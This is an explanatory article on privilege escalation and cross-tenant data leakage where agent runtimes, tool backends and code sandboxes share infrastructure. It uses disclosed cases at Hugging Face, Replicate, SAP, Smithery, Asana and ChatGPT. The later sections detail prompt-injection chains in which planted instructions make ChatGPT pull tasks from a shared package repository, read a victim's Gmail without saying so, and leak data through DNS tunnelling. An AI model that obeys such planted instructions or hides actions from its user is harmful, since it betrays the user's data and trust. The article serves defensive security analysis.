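# Privilege escalation and cross-tenant data leakage when agent runtimes and tool backends share execution services

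## How agents, tools and code execution come to share infrastructure

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by querying a database, reading a mailbox, or writing and running a program. The model produces only text, so a surrounding program, the agent runtime, sends it context, finds any requests for action (tool calls) in its reply, and passes them on. A tool backend, such as a database or mail service, then carries out the request. Requests to run code go to an execution service, which runs the code in a sandbox, a restricted environment for unvetted programs.

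Companies that host agents usually run these parts for many customers on shared machines and networks. This can lead to two problems: privilege escalation, in which a caller gains more authority than it was granted, and cross-tenant leakage, in which one tenant can read another's data. A tenant is a party whose data must be kept separate from others'. The two problems often occur together, because the extra authority gives access to another tenant's data. Time-sharing computers had both problems fifty years ago, and much of the vocabulary dates from then.

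### One request, step by step

Suppose a company sells accounting software that includes an assistant built on a cloud provider's agent platform. An employee at a bakery, one of the company's customers, asks the assistant which invoices are overdue and whether it can chart them by month.

The message reaches the accounting company's server with the employee's login. At this step the system holds a verified human identity.

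Next, the runtime assembles the context (its standing instructions, the conversation so far, and descriptions of the available tools) and calls the model. It authenticates this call with its own key or cloud identity. The employee's identity, if included, is a line of text in the prompt.

The model replies with a tool call, which contains the name of a tool (such as an invoice search) and its arguments (such as a customer number and a date range). The model doesn't have the kind of identity a login provides, and nothing in its text proves who requested the search.

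The runtime then dispatches the call under its execution role, the cloud identity under which a runtime or sandbox acts (Google's equivalent is a service account). Many products do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents find and call tools. In MCP, the application around the runtime is the host, and each tool backend sits behind a server. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes the host as the checkpoint for policy. It intercepts a request, such as one to delete a file, and holds it until a user approves it or a rule allows it. The official MCP specification requires hosts to obtain the user's consent before any tool call, though the protocol itself cannot enforce this. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that, since the version of 28 July 2026, every request is self-contained and the server does not rely on protocol-level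 state from earlier ones. Each call must therefore include whatever the server needs to know about the caller.

The backend usually receives the agent's identity because, as Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent*, agents invoke tools with their own credentials, not the end user's authorization. The invoice database therefore receives a query from "the assistant", which may have access to every customer's invoices. The chart takes a second tool call. The model writes a short program, the runtime sends it to a sandbox, and the sandbox returns the output. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this simple loop underlies a surprising fraction of deployed agents. The sandbox often has an execution role too, so that programs in it can fetch input files and save results. Any code that runs there may be able to use that role, whoever wrote it.

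Finally the runtime adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This cycle is the agent loop, and it repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Arceo and Narsing treat the whole run as a sequence of rounds, which in compact form is

$$E = \big((i_k, \phi_k, r_k)\big)_{k=1}^{n}, \qquad \phi_n = \varnothing$$

where round $k$ consists of a model call $i_k$, a tool call $\phi_k$ and a response $r_k$, and the symbol $\varnothing$ means that the last round has no tool call. The results may include text from outsiders, such as a note that a supplier typed on an invoice. In the context it sits next to the employee's question.

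An employee's login applies only to the first step unless someone has built a way to pass it to later steps.

### Five things the parts may share

How much of this path runs in one place varies. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from over 100 sandboxes on a commercial platform, each containing both the runtime and the tools it called. Who provides the sandbox also varies. According to a comparison of providers in *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's software kits for building agents include a sandbox, whereas Anthropic leaves the sandbox for its computer-use tool to the customer. Whoever provides it, requests from different people can meet at five points.

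| Shared element | What goes wrong if the sharing fails |
| --- | --- |
| Kernel | Code breaks out of its sandbox and reaches the other sandboxes on the same machine. |
| Identity | Anyone who can act under the common identity gets everything that identity may touch. |
| Network and internal services | Sandboxed code reaches a database, credential source or package store that it should never see. |
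| Stored state | Files, memory or conversation from one tenant turn up in another tenant's session. |
| Dispatch path | A backend accepts a tool call from someone who had no right to send it. |

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory, files and devices. Containers, a common and lightweight form of sandbox, use the kernel of the machine they run on. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly and runs its own kernel.

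DeepSeek's sandbox platform, DSec, combines several of these kinds of sharing. It runs the company's own training and evaluation jobs, so it does not place different customers' data side by side, but *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in more detail than commercial hosts usually offer. Because DSec's containers share a kernel, the engineers put them inside virtual machines, so that code escaping a container does not land on the bare hardware. For short tasks, the platform reuses ready-made containers with "best-effort cleanup" in between, which may leave files from earlier tasks behind. Requests from the trusted training servers can reach the sandboxes only through a single ingress service. Network rules apply per sandbox, so one may be allowed to reach the public index of Python packages but not the one for JavaScript.

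Stronger kernel isolation does not help with the other four. Code in a perfectly isolated microVM can still use an execution role the platform lets it reach, and if that role can read every customer's invoices, so can the code.

### Why operators share anyway

*Firecracker*, the 2020 paper that introduced Amazon's microVM software, explains that running customers' code on demand is economical only if many customers' workloads share the same hardware. The case for sharing is stronger with agents, because their sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for a model to finish writing. Park and colleagues found that CPUs were idle more than 80% of the time and memory more than 50%. At DeepSeek, about 90% of sandboxes use, on average, 5% or less of the processor capacity they request, and Huang and colleagues report stable operation with 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on a single machine.

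Park and colleagues replayed recorded tool calls against Amazon's price list to estimate the effect of switching each sandbox off between calls. The bill for running time fell by 65%, but the charges for saving and restoring the sandbox's state pushed the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on. According to *TideSand* (2026), the price of model output has been falling while the price of sandboxes has stayed roughly flat, so the memory that idle sandboxes hold can become a growing part of what an agent costs. Giving every tenant a full set of separate services is worse still because, as Arceo and Narsing note, the expense then grows with the number of tenants rather than with what they use.

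Start-up time also encourages sharing. According to *SpecBox* (2026), always-on containers for every tenant cost too much, while starting containers on demand adds delays of several seconds that accumulate over a task with many steps. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a sandbox whose image was not yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds to become ready with three common Python packages. Downloading and unpacking the layer that contained those packages took 15.0 of those seconds. In a separate test, a memory snapshot with one of the packages already loaded was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

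Operators cannot prepare the right packages for each customer in advance, because an agent may choose packages as it works. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent's code imported new packages after the first turn. Operators therefore use a shared package cache, an internal server that fetches packages from the internet once and supplies them to every sandbox. This also helps security, since the sandboxes need no internet access of their own. But every sandbox can reach the server, and eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* reported in September 2026 that an internal package repository, since decommissioned, had served as a channel between ChatGPT accounts.

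The danger of this sharing depends largely on whether one tenant can write where another reads. Readie clones a fresh container from a common snapshot for each request and destroys it afterwards. DSec keeps the common layers read-only and stores each sandbox's changes in a separate layer. Sivaraman and colleagues contrast their design with earlier systems that let different requests share live memory, which can weaken the isolation between them. Gaire and colleagues warn of a similar effect in MCP deployments that keep state across sessions, where a poisoned file or tool description left in one session can contaminate a later one.

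### Two levels of tenant

The word "tenant" has two meanings here, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about how serious a flaw is. The cloud provider's tenants are customers with their own accounts on the platform, such as the accounting company. The accounting company also has tenants, which are its own customers. Two of them are the bakery and the florist, and each expects the other never to see its invoices. Arceo and Narsing use the term in this second sense, for business units, customers or partners served by one shared system.

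The provider's strongest boundaries are between accounts. The bakery and the florist share one account and one execution role, so the platform cannot tell them apart unless the accounting company passes along which business each request is for and something checks it. If a flaw lets code in one session use everything the execution role permits, the bakery can see the florist's invoices. The provider can still truthfully report that its customers remained isolated, because no data crossed from one cloud account to another.

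### The confused deputy

The underlying pattern has had a name since 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, could write debugging output to a file named by the user. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to a directory called SYSX, so that it could record statistics there on how people used the programming language. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for the directory, and the billing information was lost.

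A deputy, in this sense, is a program that acts for someone else while holding authority of its own. The compiler was confused because it had authority from both the user and the licence and could not specify which to use for a given file. Its code was correct when programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the licence. Hardy finds the obvious repairs inadequate. The compiler cannot refuse all file names in other directories, because users have good reasons to name them, and it cannot carry a list of sensitive files, because the list changes.

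Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are tokens that both identify an object and authorize their holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file. Anyone can type the billing file's name, but a user with no right to that file would have no capability for it.

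An agent runtime has the same role as the compiler in the confused deputy problem. The customer number in the invoice search corresponds to the file name, and the execution role corresponds to the compiler's licence. If the number belongs to the florist and the database checks only the role, the query succeeds whoever made the request. When a model fills in the number, the same request can also go right on one run and wrong on the next.

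Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, apply here. Least privilege means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. Partly applying either principle would not have fully protected Tymshare. A licence limited to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but users could still have overwritten the statistics. The operating system did check the compiler's request, but it lacked a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which Saltzer and Schroeder require for complete mediation. Most agent platforms also check the role at the backend, but it is difficult to know for whom the role is acting.

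(A further rule on their list, least common mechanism, advises designers to keep shared machinery to a minimum, on the ground that each shared mechanism "represents a potential information path between users". Agent platforms run against that advice for the reasons of cost above.)

### Ways in and ways out

Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. It works because the application combines its own instructions and outside content in one prompt, and the model enforces no boundary between them, as David C explained for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that it will later process, such as a CV with a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

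David C regards models as "inherently confusable" deputies. A classical confused deputy can be fixed, but developers may only be able to make a model's confusion less likely and less damaging. Similarly, eSecurity Planet quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

A metadata service is a local address from which a cloud machine obtains temporary credentials for its identity, so programmers do not have to store passwords in their code. But any program on the machine may be able to request these credentials, including one that a stranger wrote, and they may then work from other machines until they expire.

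In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses, for instance by entering an internal address where the server expects a link to a picture. Because the request comes from inside the network, it reaches machines that the attacker cannot reach directly. Metadata services are a frequent target. Package caches are also exposed, and ToolsLib (2026) notes that such a flaw can turn a controlled gateway into an unintended way out.

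DNS tunnelling gets data out of a sandbox whose ordinary outgoing traffic is blocked. Many such sandboxes can still look up domain names, and the lookup service forwards each unfamiliar name to the server responsible for that domain. An attacker who runs one of these servers can have code in the sandbox look up names that encode stolen data, and can send instructions back in the answers.

### Where the attacker stands

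An attacker may be a user with a valid account who types messages or calls the platform's interfaces directly. Such an attacker can try to exploit whatever the platform accepts from callers without checking. The platform may accept a lot this way when the agent loop runs on the user's own computer. Arceo and Narsing observe that a malicious client can then skip authorization checks or alter tool calls.

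An attacker who plants text needs no account, only an email, a web page or a note on an invoice that another person's agent will read. The attack runs in the victim's session with the authority available there, so the attacker also needs a way to get the data out. David C relays a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the tools one would give the stranger.

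An attacker who can already run code in the sandbox does not need to persuade a model to do anything and can directly attack the kernel, the network and any credentials within reach. Flaws that require this access still matter, because a product that runs code for its users gives all of them this access by design. Someone who plants text can also gain it if the injected instruction is to write and run a program.

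## Cross-customer exposures at hosting platforms in 2024 and 2025

The earliest cases here come from platforms that hosted machine-learning models and training jobs rather than agents. Like an agent platform with a code tool, they ran customers' programs on machines that also served other customers. Wiz, a cloud security company, tested whether a customer could get from its own program to other customers' data. It found a way at Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, and published its reports between April and July 2024.

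The intruders in these cases were researchers who reported the flaws to the companies. Their work is good evidence of what an attacker could have done, but it cannot show whether anyone else had done it first. The same is true of a 2025 case at Smithery, which hosts tool servers. Asana's exposure that year arose in ordinary use, without an intruder.

All three companies in Wiz's reports ran customers' code on Kubernetes, a widely used system that distributes containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and a pod is one or more related containers running together on a node. Kubernetes also stores secrets, the passwords and access keys that programs in the pods need. Anyone with the right credentials can use its control interface to read secrets or start new pods.

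### Hugging Face: node credentials and a common image store

Hugging Face runs a public library of AI models. Anyone could upload a model, and the Inference API let people try it without installing it. Many models came in pickle, a Python file format that can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. Hugging Face scanned uploads and put warnings on suspicious ones, but still ran them because much of its community used pickle.

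Wiz researchers copied the public language model gpt2, altered the copy to run their code when loaded, and uploaded it as a private model. The altered model still answered ordinary questions normally, but when a prompt contained a certain keyword, it ran a command instead.

The code ran in a pod on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, where it could collect the node's temporary cloud credentials from the metadata service. Amazon's service exchanges such credentials for a cluster token with the role of a node if the caller knows the cluster's name. After a few wrong guesses, the researchers noticed that the node's cloud identity had permission, by default, to list machines, and that a tag on the machines contained the name. With the token, they listed every pod in the cluster and read secrets, which they say would have let an attacker move further through the cluster.

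Wiz mentions container escape techniques in its introduction, but the steps it describes require no kernel flaw. A pod requested credentials from an address it should not have been able to reach, and received them. Wiz calls this a fairly common misconfiguration, or insecure default, of Amazon's service. It recommends using the newer version of the metadata service with a limit on network hops. A pod is one hop further away than the node, so with a low limit the reply expires before reaching the pod.

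It is less clear how much customer data the researchers could have reached. According to Wiz, they could have accessed other customers' models, and an entry in Wiz's incident catalogue also lists those customers' applications and datasets as potentially accessible. The published steps end with listing pods and reading secrets, and do not include opening another customer's model.

Wiz found a second route through Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting small AI applications. Users of Spaces supplied a Dockerfile, a set of instructions for building a container image, which is the packaged file system from which a container starts. Some of these instructions take effect during the build and others when the application starts. Wiz first put its code in a start-up instruction, where it ran in a restrictive, well-isolated environment, and then moved the code to a build instruction.

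The build machine had an open connection to the internal registry where Hugging Face stored finished images, including those of other customers. It could download or overwrite any of them, so an attacker could have replaced another customer's application with a doctored copy. Hugging Face had evidently secured the environment meant for running customers' applications more carefully than the one that built them.

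Hugging Face said it had resolved all the issues and significantly increased the segmentation and security of the areas where models run, but it did not list the settings it changed. In the same post, it announced that it had adopted Wiz's commercial products for finding vulnerabilities and misconfigurations, so the two companies had a business relationship when they published their accounts.

Pickle stayed. Hugging Face had considered banning the format and rejected the idea for the time being, in favour of scanning, warnings and the promotion of Safetensors, a safer alternative. (The company comes up again in the next section because of an intrusion in 2026.)

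### Replicate: a trusted program on the same network

Replicate, which also ran models that customers uploaded, had designed its platform with hostile models in mind. Each model took its instructions from a companion program, director, which communicated with the rest of Replicate and held access tokens for that purpose. Replicate trusted director but not the model. *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by three Replicate staff (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024), explains how this separation failed.

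The model and director ran in separate containers but shared a network namespace, the set of network interfaces and connections that Linux makes visible to a process. The model's container also had privileges that let it capture and manipulate raw network traffic, and director's traffic to internal systems was unencrypted. A carefully built model could therefore read everything director sent, including its tokens.

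According to Cyber Security News, the Wiz researchers used this access to find an open connection from the neighbouring container to Redis, a database that Replicate used as a job queue for many customers. They had no password for Redis, but the neighbouring container had already logged in, so they devised a way to insert their own packets into its connection. Redis would then treat their commands as coming from the trusted program. Like Tymshare's operating system, it could check that a connection had authority but not who was behind a particular request.

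An attacker could have used the queue to interfere with the results of other customers' models. A May 2024 news report reproduced by Vulners quotes the researchers as saying that an attacker could also have queried customers' private models and intercepted prompts, some of which might contain personal information.

According to its staff, Replicate knew that it needed to encrypt its internal traffic but believed that the containers' network isolation gave it more time. It had missed that the model and director shared a namespace, which meant that they were not isolated from each other.

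Replicate began work on encryption when it received Wiz's report in January 2024. Wiz then advised it to remove the models' raw network access if possible. Less than 24 hours later, on 2 February, Replicate had removed the two relevant privileges from every model container, which blocked the attack. Since 20 February it has also encrypted all internal traffic from model pods. nickstenning and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

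Wiz researchers later reached Replicate's queue by a different route, starting from a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025, *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference). The toolkit lets containers use NVIDIA's graphics processors, so it is common among companies that host AI.

When a container starts, the toolkit attaches several library files to fixed places in the container's file system. It first checks that none of the file paths leads outside the container, then attaches the files one at a time. Ben-Sasson and Riancho built an image in which attaching the first file changed where the second path led. The second path was harmless when the toolkit checked it, but led to the host machine's file system by the time the toolkit used it. The attack works for anyone who controls the container image, which customers supply on platforms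 like these.

The researchers tried the flaw on two hosts. At Replicate, they found the password to the central Redis database in the node's file system, which potentially gave them access to the prompts and predictions of both public and private models. The February 2024 repairs had addressed the network between the model and director, but did not protect against an attacker who could read the node's files. At Paperspace, a service of the cloud company DigitalOcean, the node held credentials for a Kubernetes cluster of more than 700 machines, which could be used to reach customers' secrets, source code and models. The escape was the same at both companies, but the potential damage depended on what each had left on the node. NVIDIA fixed the toolkit in version 1.16.2, and both hosts worked with the researchers on repairs.

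### SAP AI Core: an internal network that trusted everyone on it

SAP AI Core is SAP's service for training and running models. Customers can give it keys to their accounts at other cloud providers so that training jobs can fetch data from them. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how the Wiz researchers began as an ordinary customer with basic permissions. They submitted a job description, and SAP's platform started a pod that ran their code, as it would for any customer.

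At first the pod could reach very little. SAP controlled traffic between pods with Istio, which places a small proxy beside each one. SAP's admission controller, which rejects pods with dangerous settings, stopped the researchers from running as root, the most powerful user on a Linux system.

But the controller allowed two other settings. One let the researchers' container see into the proxy's container, where they found an access token for the cluster's central Istio server. The other let their program run under any user ID except root's, including the one reserved for the proxy. Istio exempts its proxy from the traffic rules, so a program running under that ID could send traffic anywhere on the internal network.

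Several services on that network required no credentials. A log server returned its full configuration on request, including keys to the cloud storage where SAP kept logs from customers' pods and from its own services. SAP says the logs from its own services are not sensitive. Six file stores were open to anyone who could reach them over the network. They contained code and training data, sorted into folders by customer.

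The most serious exposure was Tiller, the server component of an older version of Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes. By default, Tiller accepts requests without authentication. The researchers read from it and obtained keys to SAP's internal stores of container images and software packages. They could also write to it, and Tiller, a deputy in Hardy's sense, installs the packages it receives using its own authority. They sent it a package that started a pod with administrator rights over the whole cluster.

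An administrator of the cluster could enter other customers' pods and take or tamper with their models and data. The administrator could also read the keys that customers had stored for outside services. The researchers read, in plain text, the keys stored in Wiz's own account for Amazon storage, SAP's HANA database and Docker Hub, a public library of container images. An attacker could have used such keys to get into customers' accounts outside SAP's platform. The query that returned these keys also returned an SAP key that gave permission to overwrite SAP's images in Google's container registry.

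Wiz argues that the takeover would have been a minor incident if the internal services had had their own defenses. The sequence of steps largely supports this, since getting past Istio gave the researchers a network connection and a token for reading Istio's configuration, while the customer data came from services that accepted any connection as trusted. Wiz also sees a more general weakness in building such platforms on Kubernetes, because the provider's management services and the customers' programs remain connected through shared interfaces, identities and machines.

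Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and repairs took nearly four months. On 16 February SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the relevant keys, but twelve days later Wiz got around the fix using two new flaws. SAP had deployed fixes for all the flaws by 15 May. Wiz gives these dates but does not describe the fixes. It also states that no customer data was compromised, presumably not counting what its own researchers saw of other customers' folders.

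### Smithery: one token for thousands of tool servers

By 2025, similar services hosted tools. Smithery is a registry of MCP servers that also runs many of the servers it lists. A developer provides a code repository, Smithery builds an image from it and runs it, and other people's agents can then call the server. Many of these servers need a key to the service behind them, such as a search engine, and the caller may send that key with the request.

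GitGuardian, a security company, found a flaw in Smithery's build stage, the same stage at which Wiz had reached Hugging Face's registry. A configuration file in the developer's repository specified which folder Smithery would copy into the build. Smithery did not check that this folder was inside the repository, so GitGuardian entered the folder one level above the repository. Entering the machine's entire disk would have failed, because the build process needed permission to read every file in the folder it copied.

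The folder one level up was the build account's home directory. It contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company that hosted Smithery's servers. The build process needed the token to access Fly.io's image registry. But Fly.io used the same type of token for the registry and for controlling machines, with only each token's privileges determining what it could do, and Smithery's token had privileges for both. Anyone holding it could access 3,243 applications and run any command on their machines. Most of these applications were hosted MCP servers, and a few were parts of Smithery's own infrastructure.

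GitGuardian recorded the incoming traffic at one hosted server and captured a request containing a key for Brave's search service. It warned that an attacker could have collected the secrets of thousands of clients. This extrapolation from one server is reasonable because the token also worked for the other servers, but nobody counted how many of them received such keys. An attacker could also have changed the servers' responses to plant prompt injections in the agents that called them.

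According to GitGuardian, Fly.io separates its machines by hardware virtualization, but this did not protect against a token that gave control of the machines from outside. The token was valid only for Smithery's organisation, so it put Smithery's tenants at risk, but not Fly.io's other customers.

The choice of credentials made the possible damage worse. GitGuardian reports that most MCP servers use fixed, long-lived keys, although the protocol's documentation recommends OAuth, a standard that gives an application a limited token instead of a permanent key. A thief can use a fixed key until someone replaces it, and fixed keys make it harder to restrict what a server may do. OAuth would not have removed the danger, however. GitGuardian points to an attack earlier in 2025 on the software company Salesloft, which, like Smithery, held credentials for many customers. The attackers exploited the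 way Salesloft stored OAuth secrets for its customers' systems.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June 2025, and Smithery acknowledged it the same day. Smithery replaced the token and deployed a partial fix on 14 June, and completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian mentioned no evidence of exploitation in the account it published that October.

### Asana: a tool backend that mixed up its customers

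In all the cases so far, someone wrote code or a build file to reach a service that was supposed to be off limits. At Asana, which makes project management software, the fault was in the tool backend, and a customer using it normally might have received another customer's data.

Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 to let assistants such as ChatGPT look up and manage a customer's tasks and projects. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have exposed information from one organisation to MCP users in others. In a notice to customers quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana said that the problem came from a bug in its own code and not from a hack or malicious activity. The bug appears to have been present since the release, about five weeks before Asana discovered it.

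According to the notice, Asana took the server down as soon as it found the bug. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's public status updates, dates the outage from 5 to 17 June. For most of that time, the updates mentioned only maintenance. They first referred to a bug on 16 June, the day Asana notified customers.

TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that roughly 1,000 customers were affected, out of more than 130,000 paying customers. Asana gave the 1,000 figure to the news site BleepingComputer. It notified every customer with at least one user of the MCP server, so the figure probably counts organisations whose data could have leaked rather than confirmed leaks. Nudge Security lists task details, project metadata, team information, comments and uploaded files as the data at risk.

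Asana also said that the exposure was limited to what the MCP user's permissions covered. It did not make clear which user it meant, but more likely it meant the person whose data leaked. If so, an employee with access to two projects could have exposed only those two rather than the whole company's work, and permissions limited how much each organisation could leak even though the boundary between organisations failed. This reading is consistent with Asana's offer to give each customer a list of its own MCP users whose data others might have read.

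There is no indication that anyone viewed another organisation's data. But users could have received it through ordinary use, and an assistant could have included it in a summary without the user noticing its source. Asana asked customers to review what they had obtained through the server and delete anything that was not theirs.

Asana published no detailed root cause, though it promised a formal post-mortem on request. Its public statements do not show which component mistook one customer for another, or whether the mistake concerned logins, stored data or something else. Outside explanations are therefore conjecture, including those of two commentators for SANS (2025), a security training organisation, who described the problem as a logic flaw and as incomplete enforcement of access controls.

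Asana reset all connections to the MCP server before bringing it back online, so every customer had to reconnect manually. Its current instructions require users of the server to sign in with their Asana accounts, and let administrators on certain plans block particular client programs. These controls determine who can connect, but the backend must still return only data that belongs to the user's organisation. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because the bug was in Asana's own code and did not depend on customer code. Without knowing the bug's cause, it is also impossible to know whether a narrower precaution would have worked, such as removing tenant identifiers from the parameters a model fills in, which a later section examines.

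## ChatGPT's code containers and their common package repository

Every ChatGPT account is a tenant of OpenAI's, because its owner expects no other user to read its contents. When a task calls for code, such as analysing a spreadsheet, ChatGPT runs the code in an isolated container. According to the security company Trend Micro, each conversation gets its own container, managed by Kubernetes. In March 2026, researchers at Check Point, another security company, published a way to send data from these containers to the public internet. On 8 September, Check Point Research published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, in which Alexey Bukhteyev described a way to pass data from one ChatGPT account to another.

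### The service that every container could reach

Code written by a model often needs software libraries that are not installed. In tests of the ChatGPT container, the developer Simon Willison (2026) found that it blocked ordinary internet requests from Python and other user code, but let pip and npm, the standard installers for Python and JavaScript packages, download through internal proxies.

The proxy in Bukhteyev's finding was Artifactory, a shared package cache made by JFrog. OpenAI says its sandboxes for training and testing models also had access to an internally hosted Artifactory, so that the models could install certain packages.

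The containers therefore could not connect to the internet or to other accounts' containers, but all of them could connect to the same Artifactory instance.

Artifactory distributes files and lets users attach properties, which are name-value pairs, to the files and folders it stores. A software team might use a property to record that somebody has approved a package. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the credentials in each container, provided for downloading packages, could also change certain properties, so an attacker did not have to steal a password or obtain a more powerful role.

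Check Point tested this with two accounts. It wrote a test property on a file in Artifactory's cache from the first account, then looked up the same file from the second and found the value there. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes Check Point as saying that the property was readable "moments later" and that data too large for one property could be split into chunks. CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026) dates the discovery to June 2026.

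The finding concerns properties, not the packages themselves. A property has no effect until a program reads it and acts on its value. If the containers had been able to replace packages, an attacker could have put code into every container that installed a replaced package, much as an attacker on Hugging Face could have overwritten other customers' images.

### Why network isolation did not stop it

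In computer security, a storage channel is a path on which one program changes stored data and another reads the change, although the system is supposed to keep the two from communicating. (In a timing channel, the receiver learns something from how long an operation takes.) The condition for a storage channel is simple to write down. For two tenants $a$ and $b$, let $W_a$ be the set of stored values that code belonging to $a$ can change, and $R_b$ the set that code belonging to $b$ can read. Then $a$ can send data to $b$ whenever

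$$W_a \cap R_b \neq \varnothing$$

and $b$ can reply if $W_b \cap R_a$ is not empty either. In OpenAI's repository, any container could read the properties that any other container had written, so both conditions held for every pair of accounts.

The condition does not mention the network. A firewall controls which machines may connect to which others, and it worked as intended here, since no traffic passed directly from one account's container to another's. The first container left a value in Artifactory, and the second container later connected to Artifactory and collected it. The firewall had to allow both connections because the containers needed them to install packages. IlSoftware.it compares the repository to a mailbox that two people can both open although they are not allowed to meet.

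Stopping the exchange required distinguishing requests that download a package from requests that change a property. A rule about addresses cannot do that because both requests go to the same address. Artifactory's own access control could, but the container's credentials permitted the change. The system checked and authorized each access, so the error was in the permissions OpenAI had granted.

In the Replicate and SAP cases, the researchers first had to get around a boundary. A ChatGPT container only had to call a documented function of a service it was meant to use, so a stronger sandbox would not have helped.

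### From a channel to a stolen mailbox

Being able to leave data for another account does not by itself give access to that account. A container checks file properties for messages only if someone makes it do so. IlSoftware.it stresses that nobody could simply pick a ChatGPT account at random and read its owner's mail.

The attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session. eSecurity Planet lists three ways to do this: the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that already contained the instruction, or use a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that another user has configured) with the instruction hidden in its configuration. After opening a shared conversation, the victim also had to send a message, but it could be an ordinary one.

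In Check Point's demonstration, the planted instruction directed ChatGPT to check the repository for tasks. The attacker, using a different account, had left a task there to read data from the Gmail account that the victim had connected to ChatGPT. When the victim asked an ordinary question, ChatGPT answered it, but also retrieved the task, carried it out and wrote the result to the repository, where the attacker's container could collect it. The answer to the victim did not mention the task.

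ChatGPT reached the victim's Gmail through a connected app, using permissions the victim had granted, and not through a flaw in the container. The model's session linked the mailbox to the container because it could both read mail through the app and run code in the container. ChatGPT was the deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example, because it used the victim's authority over the mailbox on behalf of a stranger. The repository had no authority over anyone's mail and only carried the task to the session and the result back.

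Without such a channel, an attacker can still plant instructions but needs another way to get the data out. In September 2025, the security company Radware demonstrated an attack called ShadowLeak, which eSecurity Planet cites as a precedent. A malicious email contained hidden instructions for Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that carries out long research tasks. When the agent had access to the user's Gmail, it followed the instructions and sent information from the inbox to a server the attacker controlled. An attacker using the package repository needed only a second ChatGPT account instead of a server.

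The repository also let the attacker change the task later. A planted prompt normally has to contain everything the attacker wants done, but this one only had to make ChatGPT check for tasks. An attacker could therefore have circulated one prompt widely and decided afterwards what to request from the people who used it.

Besides Gmail, the attacker could have used the same method to target the conversation's history, files in the container, and other connected services such as Google Drive, Microsoft Teams or GitHub. The victim's settings limited the damage, so someone who had connected no apps could lose only what was in the conversation and its files.

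According to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026), a small label reading "Talked to Gmail" appeared with ChatGPT's answer during the attack. The label appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail, so an attentive victim could have discovered the theft but not prevented it. ChatGPT also has an "Always ask" setting, which requires the user's approval before a connected app performs an action. With it on, the victim would probably have seen an unexpected request for Gmail in time to refuse it, although a user who had asked about email anyway might well have approved it.

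No one is known to have used the channel for a real attack. Security Arsenal's *ChatGPT Prompt Injection Flaw Exfiltrated Gmail Data to Attacker Account* (2026) noted this on the day Check Point published, which was early to judge. Outsiders could not have checked the repository's records in any case.

OpenAI has confirmed that it took the Artifactory instance out of service. Mynavi News presents this as a response to Check Point's report, but CNews reports only that the channel had stopped working by the time Check Point finished writing. Press coverage does not describe what replaced the instance, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI changed the design or only removed this instance.

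### The earlier channel through DNS

The March finding concerned the same containers but a different permitted service, DNS. OpenAI had described the code environment as unable to make direct outbound network requests, and the researchers' attempts to connect to outside hosts failed. But the containers could still look up domain names. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) shows that this was enough for DNS tunnelling in both directions.

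This attack also began with a planted instruction. A user might paste in a prompt advertised as a productivity aid or as a trick for unlocking paid features. The second disguise is clever because anyone who expects a trick will also expect the prompt to contain some text they don't understand. Once the user had pasted it in, every new message in the conversation could leak. Depending on the prompt, ChatGPT could send the user's own words, text from uploaded files, or conclusions it had drawn from them. If the channel can carry only a little data, the conclusions may be the best choice for an attacker, since a summary of a long contract is much shorter than the contract.

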